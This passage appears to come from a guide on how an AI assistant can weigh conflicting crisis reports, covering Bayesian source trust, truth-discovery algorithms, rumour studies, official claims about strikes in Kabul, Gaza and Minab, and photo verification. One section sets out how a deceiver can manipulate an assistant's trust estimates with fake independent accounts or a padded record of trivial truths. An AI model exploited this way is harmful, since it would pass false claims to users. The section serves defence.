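The ratio is 6, which raises the claim's probability from 5% to 24%. The post also changes how far the resident can be trusted. A reliable resident posts the claim only if a missile struck, so the probability that the resident is reliable and posts it is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The probability that the resident is a randomiser and posts it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Reliable residents account for 0.03 of the total 0.15, so trust in the resident falls from 60% to 20%.

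The post has made the claim more probable but lowered trust in its author. This is reasonable because such a claim is rarely true, so a reliable person would rarely make it, while a careless one might make it on any night. In this model, trust falls when the claim's prior probability is below the random reporting rate and rises when it is above. With a prior of 50%, the same post would raise the claim's probability to 86% and trust in the author to 71%.

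Officers using the Admiralty code can therefore sensibly judge source and information separately before a report arrives, but once it does, the two judgements depend on each other. *From Unreliable Sources* interprets the letter as roughly the likelihood in Bayes' rule and the number as roughly the prior, and objects that the code lists the two without ever multiplying them. Grading by feel can also count a claim's implausibility twice. Suppose a grader marks the resident down to 20% because the missile claim is implausible, and then uses that lower mark to weigh the same claim. The result is 9% instead of 24%. Graders should base the letter on the source's record before the report, and change it only after weighing the report.

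If a second resident with the same starting values independently reports a missile, the probability that the claim is true rises to 65% and trust in each resident recovers to 55%. A third such report raises the probability to 92% and trust to 77%, above its starting value.

The model treats each statement by a randomiser as a fresh coin toss, so a second identical post from the first resident would raise the claim's probability from 24% to 48%. In practice, someone who makes up a report of a missile will keep repeating it, so an assistant should count the second post as a copy of the first. The model is just as crude about contradiction. It treats any source that reports an explosion and later withdraws the report as unreliable, although people who correct themselves during a crisis are often the ones worth following.

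### How a deliberate deceiver breaks the model

The model can still represent simple bias. If unreliable residents are partisans who would say "missile" nine times in ten regardless of the facts, the random rate becomes 0.9, and the post raises the claim's probability only from 5% to 12%.

A deceiver who controls several accounts does more damage, because the assistant multiplies their ratios as if they were separate witnesses. In the first port example, three fake residents would lead the assistant to assign a 94% probability to an explosion that never happened. Copy detection won't find these accounts if the deceiver writes different text for each, and Metales and colleagues leave this kind of collusion as an open problem. A patient deceiver can also build a good record with accurate but trivial reports, then use it to make one important lie believable. A good record on small matters is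 therefore weak evidence that a source is reliable on important ones, especially when the source would gain from being believed.

An assistant also can't expect to identify a liar just by listening for longer. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports from one source and revised their trust after each. The agents began with about two-thirds trust in the source and no opinion on the claim. They failed against a consistent liar because the first lie made the false claim seem more likely, and the next lie then agreed with what they already believed. A rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that always say the opposite of the truth, but it failed too. Agents that never changed their level of trust were about as accurate as those that did. An assistant therefore has to judge a source's reliability from earlier claims that somebody has since confirmed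 or refuted.

### Truth-discovery algorithms

When many sources answer many questions, a truth-discovery algorithm can try to estimate the sources' reliability and the facts together. It starts by weighting all sources equally and treats the most common answer to each question as provisionally true. It then scores each source by how often it gave those answers, recounts the votes with more weight for higher-scoring sources, and repeats until the results settle. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applied this idea to retrieval, using a weighted vote among the answers that different sources support.

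Combining reports is useful for estimating earthquake death tolls, because hundreds of posts give different numbers and the right one keeps changing. The US Geological Survey's PAGER system forecasts deaths within about half an hour of a major earthquake, and staff later collected casualty reports by hand to improve the forecast. *Near-real-time earthquake-induced fatality estimation* (Wang, Engler and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) describes a system that automates the collection. A language model extracts casualty figures from posts in many languages. A truth-discovery step then estimates the true toll from the conflicting claims, subject to physical constraints (for example, a running total of deaths should not fall). A Bayesian step uses the result to update the loss forecast. In live tests on earthquakes in 2021 and 2022, the system was faster than manual collection and about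 as accurate.

An estimate as accurate as the manual count can still be wrong about the final toll, because early counts tend to be too low. *Near real-time updating of pager loss estimates* (2021) describes first reports from officials and media as uncertain and often undercounted, but treats their growth over time as useful for forecasting. An assistant asked about deaths two hours after an earthquake can therefore improve on the latest figure by also reporting how fast the count is rising.

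*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) used a language model to compare over 200,000 posts about six earthquakes with PAGER's estimates. The model rated each claim's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings varied from post to post, as intended, but the evaluation didn't include a check of whether the posts rated plausible were true. A plausibility score of this kind is also largely a prior taken from PAGER, so using it to correct PAGER's forecast would count that forecast twice.

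The main weakness of truth discovery is that it rewards agreement. If a bloc of sources repeats the same error and makes it the most common answer, the method rates those sources as more reliable and gives them still more weight. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) demonstrated this with 13 AI agents built on five underlying models. On a set of 160 exam questions, the six agents that shared the weakest model were right 43–49% of the time, and the four that shared the best were right 76–83% of the time. Standard algorithms ranked the weak bloc as the most reliable. A plain majority vote got 62.4% of the questions right, while an algorithm that counted each family of agents as roughly one vote got 71.6%. On a set of 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, with 67.4% for the majority vote and 70.7% for the algorithm.

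Discounting a bloc can also do harm, because sometimes the bloc is right. Across 2,852 combinations of agents, the discount helped when the largest bloc was weaker than the rest and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without some known answers. As few as 20 questions with known answers made the problem much easier. With those, picking the best agent beat every method of combining agents on three of the four tests.

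These were exam questions, and news outlets copy in less orderly ways than programs built on the same model. Still, a record of how twenty earlier claims by a ministry turned out is probably more useful to an assistant than any algorithm that measures the ministry's agreement with other sources tonight. The assistant can also look up who copied whom. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) points out that earlier methods that discount copiers had to infer copying from statistical agreement because they could not observe it.

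### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has counted how often residents of a port report explosions that didn't happen, so the 0.2 in the example is made up, and "69%" may look like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. Working systems have the same problem. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system for health questions that multiplies each document's relevance by a factor for its type of source, with 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for posts by users. The paper calls these values assumptions and tests how much the results depend on them. In the port example, they would give a ministry statement more than twice the score of an equally relevant eyewitness post.

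An assistant can vary the guesses to see which ones affect the result. The table starts from the case where each later report has an even chance of being a copy, which gave a probability of 69%, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% to 40% | 50% to 86% |
| Chance that a source reports a real explosion | 0.7 to 0.9 | 64% to 74% |
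| Chance that a source reports an imaginary one | 0.4 to 0.1 | 45% to 84% |
| Chance that a later report is a copy | 100% to 0% | 50% to 94% |

The result depends most on the assumption about copying, which an assistant can check in a few minutes by opening the three posts and looking for a common origin. The prior and the false-alarm rate matter nearly as much, but they are harder to estimate during the night. The share of real explosions that the sources would miss hardly matters here.

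This defence has limits. If all four assumptions move together to the unfavourable ends of their ranges, the probability is 16%, and at the favourable ends it is above 99%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 69% alone, because it shows the user that the evidence does not yet settle the question. In other cases the guesses scarcely matter. *From Unreliable Sources* makes this point about detailed, independent agreement, where the likelihoods under the competing explanations differ so much that no reasonable change in the inputs would reverse the conclusion.

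A single probability can also hide a contradiction between sources. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability in which some belief can be left uncommitted. Suppose one report supports a missile at 0.9 and another supports a gas leak at 0.9, with 0.1 left uncommitted in each. The classic rule for combining them discards the contradiction and gives 0.47 to each cause, which looks like a well-informed toss-up. If the contradiction counts as uncertainty instead, each cause gets 0.09 and 0.82 stays uncommitted. The system uses this last figure to decide whether to answer, explain the disagreement or abstain. On a set of ambiguous questions, it gave unsupported answers an estimated 34.8% of the time, against 45.3% for an earlier retrieval method. But this approach is as vulnerable to copying as Bayes' rule. Two copies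 of a page that supports a missile at 0.5 combine to give 0.75, so the sources still have to be traced first.

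## How unverified reports and official claims go wrong in the first hours

Every likelihood ratio in the port example depended on a guess about how often such sources report things that never happened. Researchers have measured something close to this for social media rumours by counting how many widely shared claims prove true and tracking how long people take to find out. For official statements, the best evidence comes from later investigations of individual cases.

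### How rumours settle

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, followed Twitter rumours around nine events in 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news, including the Sydney café siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The other four were single stories, such as a claim that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola. The team collected posts as events unfolded and kept those with many retweets. Journalists who had tracked the events then picked out the rumours, meaning circulating claims that nobody had yet verified. They later marked each rumour as true, false or still unverified and, where they could, identified the post that settled it.

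In a random sample of 330 rumour posts with their replies, 159 were true (48%), 68 were false (21%) and 103 were never settled (31%). Of the rumours that were settled, 70% were true. An assistant shouldn't use that figure as the chance that a random post is right, because the sample contained only posts that had spread widely. Its 330 threads also covered just 140 stories, so popular stories counted many times. The 70% leaves out the unsettled rumours too. Counting them, the share of true rumours could be anywhere from 48%, if all of them were false, to 79%, if all were true.

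The median true rumour took about 2 hours to settle, and the median false one took over 14. This makes sense because a single police spokesman or clear photograph can confirm that something happened, while showing that it didn't may require searching the whole building.

How long a rumour has gone unconfirmed is therefore evidence about whether it is true. Suppose 70% of rumours are true at the start. After 14 hours about half of the false ones are still unresolved, and suppose that only one in ten of the true ones is. The unresolved rumours are then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 true and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 false, so the chance that any one of them is true has fallen to 32%. The one in ten is a guess, and the timings come from only the 129 rumours for which the journalists found a Twitter post that settled the matter. The calculation also assumes that somebody can check the rumour, whereas a claim about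 the cargo of a ship at sea can stay unresolved for weeks whether or not it is true.

Most of the other clues that a reader might use were nearly worthless before a rumour settled:

| Clue, before the rumour settled | True rumours | False rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of posts offering some evidence | 85% | 89% |
| Median share of posts expressing certainty | 58% | 62% |

"Evidence" here included a link, a picture, a quotation or an argument, so an assistant learns little from the presence of a link and has to open it. Replies leaned slightly towards supporting a rumour, whether it was true or false. None of the widely shared posts that started threads denied a false rumour before the rumour was resolved. An assistant that finds no denial and concludes that a claim is probably true would have been misled by every false rumour in the sample.

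Reputation didn't help much in telling true rumours from false ones either. Of the 42 accounts with the most followers relative to the number they followed, 38 belonged to news organisations. Accounts of this kind tended to back rumours confidently and with links, whether or not the rumours proved true. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that competition to publish can make verification secondary.

Earlier studies disagree about how well crowds correct themselves. One study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile, cited by Zubiaga and colleagues, found about as many posts debunking false rumours as supporting them. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, supporting posts outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1 for the three false rumours that researchers examined. All these figures describe Twitter as it was a decade or more ago, before language models could write a plausible eyewitness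 account in seconds. True rumours probably still settle before false ones, but the number of hours each takes may have changed.

### Mistakes that recur

One of those Boston rumours named an innocent missing student as a bomber. Such mistakes are easy to make because a resemblance seems like stronger evidence than it is. If one man in 10,000 resembles the figure in a blurred photograph as closely as the suspect does, a city with a million men has about a hundred who match, and resemblance alone gives each of them about a 1% chance of being the attacker. A wrong name can also put someone in danger, so an assistant has good reason not to repeat a name until the police or prosecutors have released it.

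Reports of a second gunman are common after shootings. Echoes, armed police in plain clothes and an attacker who changes position can all produce them. *Pre-hospital management of mass casualty civilian shootings*, a review of medical reports, covers 14 attacks, four of them (29%) by several shooters. That share is probably too high as a base rate, because doctors tend to write about the largest attacks, and the review includes Mumbai and Paris. If the true figure is 20%, and witnesses report a second gunman in 90% of attacks with several shooters and 50% of attacks with only one, such a report raises the probability only to 31%. The assistant should still mention the report, since people nearby may need to stay indoors, but should say that it is unconfirmed.

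People can also add false details to a real event. After an accident at the oil company Cosmo Oil following Japan's March 2011 earthquake, a rumour spread that the rain would contain harmful chemicals. *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* reports that the rumour and its corrections were hard to separate by keyword because both used the same words. The researchers had to read about 10,000 tweets to work out rules for telling them apart. An assistant that counts search results about toxic rain may similarly count a correction as another report of it.

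An assistant can mistake an old event for a new one. A search for a fire at a port may return a three-year-old article that says another fire broke out there "last night". The assistant can avoid this mistake by finding the publication date before reading further.

A reliable organisation's genuine account can still carry a false report. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that bombs had hit the White House and injured Barack Obama, and US stock markets fell. The agency deserved an A for reliability in the Admiralty code, but it had not written the post. Checking the agency's website would have been a better test of the report than relying on its record.

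### What attribution in news reports is worth

News agencies protect themselves from such errors partly by saying who told them what. On 10 November 2023 Israel lowered its count of the people killed in the Hamas attack of 7 October from 1,400 to about 1,200. Reuters (2023) attributed the new figure to a written statement by Lior Haiat, a foreign ministry spokesperson, and added that he gave no reason for the change. But Haiat did give AFP a reason. Al Arabiya's *Israel revises down death toll from October 7 Hamas attack* (2023) quotes his explanation that many unidentified corpses now seemed to belong to the attackers. Michigan Public (2023) carried a report that Israeli media had cited unnamed officials, who said that investigators had at first misidentified some remains.

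An assistant that read only the Reuters story would have told its user that Israel had not explained the revision. One that read all three stories might have counted three confirmations of the new toll, though each story took the official figure from a single spokesman. Attribution lets a reader trace a claim, but only wording such as "a reporter at the scene counted" or "the agency verified the video" shows that the agency has checked it.

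Officially attributed figures also go out of date quickly. *NPR Updates Death Toll After Venezuelan Earthquakes*, from Stealth Edit Watch, a site that records changes to published articles, shows two versions of one report. The earlier version cited Venezuela's acting president for a death toll well above the first figure of 32. The later version cited the president of the National Assembly, who reported 188 dead and 157 missing. Both versions named an official, but a reader who saw only one would not have known that the number had changed between them. An assistant should therefore record the speaker, the figure and the time together.

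Government agencies sometimes rely on press reports too. *Notes from the Field*, a report on deaths related to Hurricane Ida in 2021, explains that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses media reports of confirmed and unconfirmed deaths to guide its early public messages. This is a sensible way to warn people quickly, but an official warning about a cause of death and a newspaper story about the same deaths may then both rest on one reporter's work.

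### What gives an official statement its weight

An official statement can change what people believe even when they can't check it. Zubiaga and colleagues describe a wartime study in which 69% of one group of American students thought losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government admitted. Five days later, after President Roosevelt had addressed the subject, 46% of a comparable group thought so.

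Whether such a shift is reasonable depends on the statement's likelihood ratio, which depends first on whether the government has access to the facts. If it cannot tell whether a claim is true, it will make the same statement either way, and the ratio is 1 however honest the government is. A government with a stake in the answer might make the claim even if it were false, which also pushes the ratio towards 1. The ratio is higher if being caught in a false claim would hurt the government, provided that someone can check soon enough to matter. Admissions against interest have the highest ratios, because officials rarely say something that harms their own side unless it is true.

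An army's admission that it killed civilians is much stronger evidence than its statement that it has no indication of civilian deaths. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an army has just carried out an air strike, and an assistant puts the chance that civilians died at 50%. The army would say it has no indication of civilian deaths 95% of the time if no civilians died, and 70% of the time if some did, because it doesn't know yet or doesn't want to say. That statement lowers the chance of civilian deaths only to 42%. If the army instead announces that it killed civilians, the chance rises to 98%, because it would announce this perhaps 20% of the time when it had killed civilians and 0.5% of the time when it hadn't, a ratio of 40.

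Most official statements contain several claims, and the answers differ for each.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes that day's statement from Central Command. In it, a spokesman said he was "confident we successfully hit the target", took "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of explosives in the car, and said there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. Local journalists and activists soon published footage of dead civilians, and the Pentagon then said it was "unclear what may have happened", as The Intercept (2021) reported the next day.

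On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, was firmer, saying "we know" that there were secondary explosions and that at least one of the dead was a facilitator for ISIS, the Islamic State group (transcript of the *U.S. Department of Defense's Press Briefing on the End of the U.S. War in Afghanistan*). On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, withdrew almost all of this in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). The driver had worked for an American aid organisation.

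| Early claim | Basis for it | Position on 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| The missile hit the intended car | Drone video | Correct, but it was the wrong car to strike |
| Secondary explosions occurred | Flames larger than the missile should have caused | Most likely gas from a propane tank behind the car |
| The car held explosives | An inference from the flames | Investigators couldn't rule out a small amount |
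| An ISIS facilitator died | "A variety of other means" | The dead were unlikely to have had links to the group |
| No indications of civilian deaths | The strike team's view of the compound | As many as ten civilians died, up to seven of them children |

The military had very good access to the evidence for some of these claims and poor access for others. It had up to six drones over the city that morning, watched the Corolla for about eight hours and received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about threats in a day and a half. It could see men loading the car but not what they were loading. According to the intelligence, the attackers would use a white Corolla, and this one had stopped at a compound that McKenzie still linked to ISIS-K, the group's Afghan branch, after the retraction. So it may well have been an honest mistake. An outsider needed to ask not only whether the generals were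 lying but, more usefully, how anyone watching from the air could know who was in the car.

Sincere belief doesn't fully explain the military's early statements, though. According to files The New York Times later obtained, six of nine witnesses in the military's investigation learned almost immediately that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead. Business Insider reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told Congress the military knew of civilian deaths within "several hours". The spokesman may not have known this when he wrote the first statement. "No indications at this time" describes only what one office has heard so far, and an assistant that shortens it to "no civilians died" changes its meaning.

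McKenzie's admission deserves heavy weight because it damaged the military. It came a week after The New York Times had identified the driver, when continued denial would have done further damage, but that hardly makes it less believable. The parts of the same briefing that favoured the military deserve less weight. McKenzie stressed that the strike "was not a rushed strike", then told a reporter a few minutes later that the team had acted under "extreme time pressure". *JURIST's Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors (2021)* covers a further inquiry, by an Air Force general, which blamed a series of errors and found no criminal negligence. That may be right, but an armed force would prefer that conclusion about itself, so it needs more outside support than the admission did.

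### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The health ministry in Hamas-run Gaza blamed an Israeli air strike. Israel blamed a misfired rocket launched by Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group. Both had an obvious interest in the answer, and Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that Israeli and Palestinian authorities had both failed for decades to investigate such incidents credibly.

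The circumstances didn't settle the question either. A barrage of Palestinian rockets had taken off about five kilometres from the hospital 43 seconds before the blast, and estimates based on Israeli military data suggest 10–20% of rockets from Gaza fail. But Israeli forces were also bombing the neighbourhoods around the hospital, and their aircraft were nearby.

Physical evidence was more informative than either statement. Human Rights Watch used photographs to measure a crater about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, far too small for a large air-dropped bomb. The sound before the blast was consistent with a rocket or missile, and the fireball with burning propellant. Human Rights Watch concluded that a large bomb was highly unlikely and that a rocket-propelled munition of a type Palestinian groups commonly use had probably hit the grounds. It could not determine who had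 fired the rocket.

The missing fragments are also evidence. A witness told Human Rights Watch that interior ministry employees had taken all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the shrapnel to the world, but another later said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Suppose the authorities would have failed to produce fragments 25% of the time if the weapon was an Israeli bomb, given the chaos of the war, and 95% of the time if it was a Palestinian rocket. Their failure to show any is then evidence for the rocket by a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. A failure to produce evidence is most informative when the party had the evidence and a strong reason to show it.

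Israel's evidence also had faults. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, The New York Times found that a video the Israeli military had highlighted showed a different projectile from the one that hit the hospital. This removes a reason to believe the Israeli account but doesn't prove it false. Most outside investigations still favoured a Palestinian rocket as the cause, although Airwars still listed the incident as contested in October 2025.

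Two days after the blast, Landay quoted a US intelligence report for Reuters: "We judge that Israel was not responsible." The United States had better sensors than any newsroom, but it was also Israel's ally. According to *The Federal's US intelligence estimates 100-300 died in hospital blast*, the report noted that no impact crater was visible, but Deccan Herald pointed to footage from the day after the blast that showed a small one. An assistant could reasonably have become more confident in the US conclusion while staying cautious about the report's description of the site.

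The death tolls differed even more:

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Gaza health ministry, first figure | 500 |
| Gaza health ministry, next day | 471 |
| Director of al-Shifa hospital, which received the victims | About 250 |
| US intelligence | 100–300, probably near the low end |
| Airwars, from names and relatives' posts | At least 63 |

The last figure is a minimum because it leaves out anyone whose relatives did not post, so it doesn't contradict the others. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate 471 and thought it out of proportion to the damage. The estimate from al-Shifa's director is the most informative, because he ran the hospital that received the bodies and his figure was about half that of the health ministry in his own territory. It also falls within the American range, though US analysts may have used it. A toll in the low hundreds seems most likely.

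The ministry can still be a reliable source on some things. Airwars matched many of the victims it had found online to names and identity numbers on the ministry's published casualty list. Relatives can check a list of named people, which makes it a different sort of claim from a round total given on the night of an explosion.

### Counting one's own dead and the enemy's

Israel's revision of the 7 October toll is close to an admission against interest, because a lower figure gave its critics something to use and did not help its case against Hamas. Haiat also warned that the number might change again. An assistant should have adopted 1,200 at once. It could also have placed more trust in Israel's counts of its own dead, but that added trust would not extend to Israeli claims about who had bombed what in Gaza.

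Figures from the war in Ukraine fit the same pattern. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 analysis of almost 5,000 reports, which found that Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30% and that both sides exaggerated each other's losses. A government that announces heavy enemy casualties has poor access to the facts, a strong interest in exaggerating and little fear of being caught. All three suggest that the ratio for such a claim is near 1.

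### Which way early death tolls move

After an earthquake, the official death toll almost always rises. *Rapid estimation of earthquake fatalities in China using an empirical regression method* draws on 206 earthquake records from 1900 to 2016. Officials had typically certified half of the eventual deaths after 23 hours, 80% after 77 hours and 99% after 164 hours, or about a week. An assistant should therefore tell a user who asks on the first evening that the final toll may be more than double the current one.

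In some earthquakes the gap is much larger. Infrastructure News' *Estimate quake death tolls to save lives, expert urges* reports that 16 hours after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, the BBC put the toll at 108. After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, Chinese state media reported no more than a few thousand dead or missing for several days, and the article gives a final toll of over 87,000. The Chinese study puts the deaths at 69,227. The higher number includes people whom rescuers never found, so the "final toll" depends on whether the missing are counted.

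An estimate for L'Aquila, made within 22 minutes of the earthquake, was 275 deaths, with a range of 25 to 525. The central figure was close to the true toll, but the range was wide. Such an estimate is honest for the first half hour, and more useful than waiting for the first official count and treating it as complete.

Ordinary administrative counts change less. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts (2020)* examined 2,100 revisions to US counties' death counts early in the pandemic. Only 582 changed a count by more than two deaths, and 354 of those (61%) were increases. Of the 61 revisions that exceeded 200 deaths, 57 were increases. This mainly shows that large corrections tend to be upward when the errors come from late paperwork. The pattern may not hold for breaking news or for counts that armies dispute.

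The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts war deaths from news stories and other public reports. It warns that the true number is quite likely to be higher than its best estimate and very unlikely to be lower. Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's coders how far off they thought the figures were. Their answers implied an average of about two deaths for an event recorded with one, and about 130 for an event recorded with 100. The coders thought figures above roughly 23,000 were slightly too high.

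These are expert opinions about the coders' own work, and nobody has checked them against a full count. They also concern figures the coders had already screened under cautious rules. If an assistant had applied the 30% increase to the ministry's first figure for Al-Ahli, it would have raised 500 to 650, which is further from every other estimate. The coders were also judging only reported events. Vesco and colleagues cite a study in which international news covered only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008.

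Whether an early death toll rises or falls depends on how the first number was produced. If rescuers are adding bodies one at a time, the figure is a minimum and will rise. If an official estimated the total from the size of a crowd, or counted remains before anyone identified them, it can fall. Israel's figure fell by 14% and the Gaza ministry's by 6%, while the Kabul figure rose from zero to ten. An assistant should look for signs of how a figure was produced. A round 500 reported the same evening is probably an estimate, while 309 is probably a count.

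UCDP balances speed and accuracy by publishing its data twice. Its monthly dataset contains events that will probably qualify for the annual one, but according to the UCDP codebook, the annual version will drop some of these and add others. An AI assistant's answers during a crisis could carry a similar warning that they may be revised.

### Whether official figures deserve a presumption

It is reasonable to argue that assistants should presume official figures are right. During a disaster, officials run the hospitals, the morgues and the radar. An assistant that sets aside their figures usually falls back on social media, where a third of the rumours in Zubiaga's sample were never resolved. Governments also correct themselves. Central Command opened its investigation within a day of the Kabul strike and reversed its account in under three weeks, and Israel lowered a death toll that it could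 have left unchanged. The press isn't neutral either. Vesco and colleagues describe research on the Libyan revolution in which media in non-democracies ignored government atrocities and over-reported those of rebels, while media in democracies did the opposite.

The opposing view is that parties to a conflict should get no presumption of accuracy, because we mostly learn about false statements when an outsider has the means to expose them. Journalists reached the family in Kabul, but in many places nobody can reach the people affected. The New York Times reported that the US military hid a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2022 the authorities in Gaza detained two Palestinian journalists who were investigating rocket misfires. Blocking inspection makes a government's record look better than it should, so an assistant that grades governments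 by their known errors rewards the obstruction. A presumption also favours whichever side speaks first, and armies with press offices can issue statements very quickly.

The second argument is stronger for claims about who fired, what the target was, and whether civilians died, which matter most in a war. In the Kabul and Al-Ahli cases, the first official answers were wrong, unproven or backed by faulty evidence. The first argument is stronger when an official body is counting things in its own custody and has no enemy to blame, as after an earthquake. Much of the disagreement disappears if the assistant sets its default by the type of claim instead of the type of speaker. The arguments still conflict in cases like a ministry's total of its own civilian dead, where the ministry has good access to the facts and a strong interest in the number. In those cases the assistant has to look for a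 list of names, and say so if none exists yet.

Declining to presume that an official claim is true doesn't mean presuming that it is false. If an army would deny a strike whether or not it had carried one out, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that it was responsible. Treating the denial as proof of guilt is the same error as treating it as proof of innocence.

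## Checking photographs, video and satellite images

Investigators of the Al-Ahli explosion learned more from photographs of the crater than from either government's statement. Pictures can also mislead in several ways that are easy to confuse, so an assistant that receives one has to ask separately whether it is authentic, whether it comes from the claimed place and time, and whether it shows what the caption says. A picture is authentic if a camera recorded the scene and nobody has since altered the picture in a way that changes its meaning.

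Whether an image is genuine, whether it shows the event claimed, and whether that event happened are separate questions, and the answers often differ. In September 2026 a Facebook page illustrated a post about two burning oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz with a photograph of an exploding ship. VERA Files' *Vessel explosion photo is from Istanbul, NOT the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) traces the photograph to an older original on Getty Images. The German broadcaster DW found that a satellite picture supposedly showing an Israeli research institute after an Iranian strike actually showed Israeli damage in Iran. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact identified a fake funeral scene linked to a real attack. *AI on the frontlines*, from the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking network, describes a video of Israel's prime minister that combined real footage with an AI-generated voice.

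| Picture | Authentic? | From the claimed place and time? | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding ship "in the Strait of Hormuz" | Yes | No, Istanbul | Two tankers did catch fire |
| Damaged "Israeli institute" seen from space | Yes | No, Iran | Israel had caused the damage |
| Iranian parents leaning over body bags | No | No such scene | A strike on a school did kill children |
| Benjamin Netanyahu speaking Farsi | Picture yes, voice no | Not in dispute | His office did post the message |

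The verdict "false" would fit all four, but a user who heard only that might conclude that no tanker had burned and no child had died.

### What each step can establish

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, sets standards for using such material in legal inquiries. It divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content. Under the protocol, investigators should also save each item when they collect it, along with its web address, the time of collection and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Saving items promptly matters in a crisis because posts can vanish within hours.

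Checking usually starts with a search for the earliest copy. If a copy predates the event, the picture can't show the event. Finding no older copy proves much less. Suppose 40% of the dramatic pictures in the first hour are recycled, and a reverse image search finds the original for 70% of those. A picture with no match would still have about a 17% chance of being recycled. Time is also short. EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, written during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, estimated that old footage swamps genuine eyewitness material after about 30 minutes, and warned that this window was shrinking.

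Metadata are the details a camera stores with a file, such as the date, the device and sometimes the coordinates. They help most when the person who filmed can send the original file. Social media platforms often strip metadata on upload, so missing metadata are not evidence of forgery. A plausible date still needs checking because anyone can edit it. Even a genuine timestamp is ambiguous without a time zone. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News dates one post by Iran's foreign minister to 3 March, but the copy embedded in the same article is dated 2 March.

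Geolocation means matching fixed features in a picture to maps and satellite images. A flat roof alone matches thousands of buildings, but a flat roof, a line of pylons and a road junction in the right positions match very few places. A good match establishes the place, but not the date or whether the picture is authentic. DW examined a supposed satellite picture from the 2026 war in which someone had probably used AI to add plumes of fire to a real image, so its fixed features would still have matched the location perfectly.

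Investigators can often work out the time of day from shadows, a technique called chronolocation. On 28 February in Minab, a city in southern Iran, a three-metre pole casts a shadow of about 2.2 metres at 11:22 and 3.8 metres at 14:30. Length is less useful around midday, because the shadow is as long at 12:26 as at 11:22. But it changes direction by about 27 degrees between those times, so an investigator who has geolocated the video and knows which way the camera faced can still tell them apart. Shadows can't identify the year, and the sun follows almost the same path in mid-October as in late February. To establish the date, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the weather that day, a half-finished building or smoke from a known fire.

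The delay between an explosion's flash and its sound provides another check on a video. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the bang from a missile that lands 2.5 kilometres away reaches the camera about seven seconds after the flash. If the two coincide, either the estimated distance is wrong or somebody has altered the audio.

Footage from a second camera is good protection against forgery, since a forger would have to keep the smoke, damage and light consistent from another position. But what looks like a second view may be a repost of the first clip that has been cropped, mirrored or filmed off a screen. An assistant should count the original and its reposts as one report, as it would with reprinted articles.

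The cause of damage is usually the hardest thing to establish. A picture can show that a building burned without showing why. Craters, fragments and holes in roofs can narrow down the weapon, and the weapon may narrow down who fired it, but each inference can be wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure what the missile was, 95% sure that only one side has that type, and 90% sure that the same salvo hit the building in question. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all three are correct is only about 77%.

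### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed much of Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Officials later put the death toll at 156, including 120 pupils. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy compound and had once been part of it. Satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016 and a football pitch in the school grounds by 2017.

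The governments involved made these statements in the first two weeks:

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister | The building was a girls' primary school, bombed in daylight, and dozens of children were dead |
| 1 March | US Central Command | It was aware of reports of civilian harm and was looking into them |
| 4 March | Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | The Pentagon was investigating, and the US would not deliberately target a school |
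| 4 March | Israel's military | It did not know who was responsible and knew of no Israeli operation in the area |
| 7 March | President Trump | Iran did it, because its munitions are inaccurate |
| 13 March | Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | There would be a thorough investigation |

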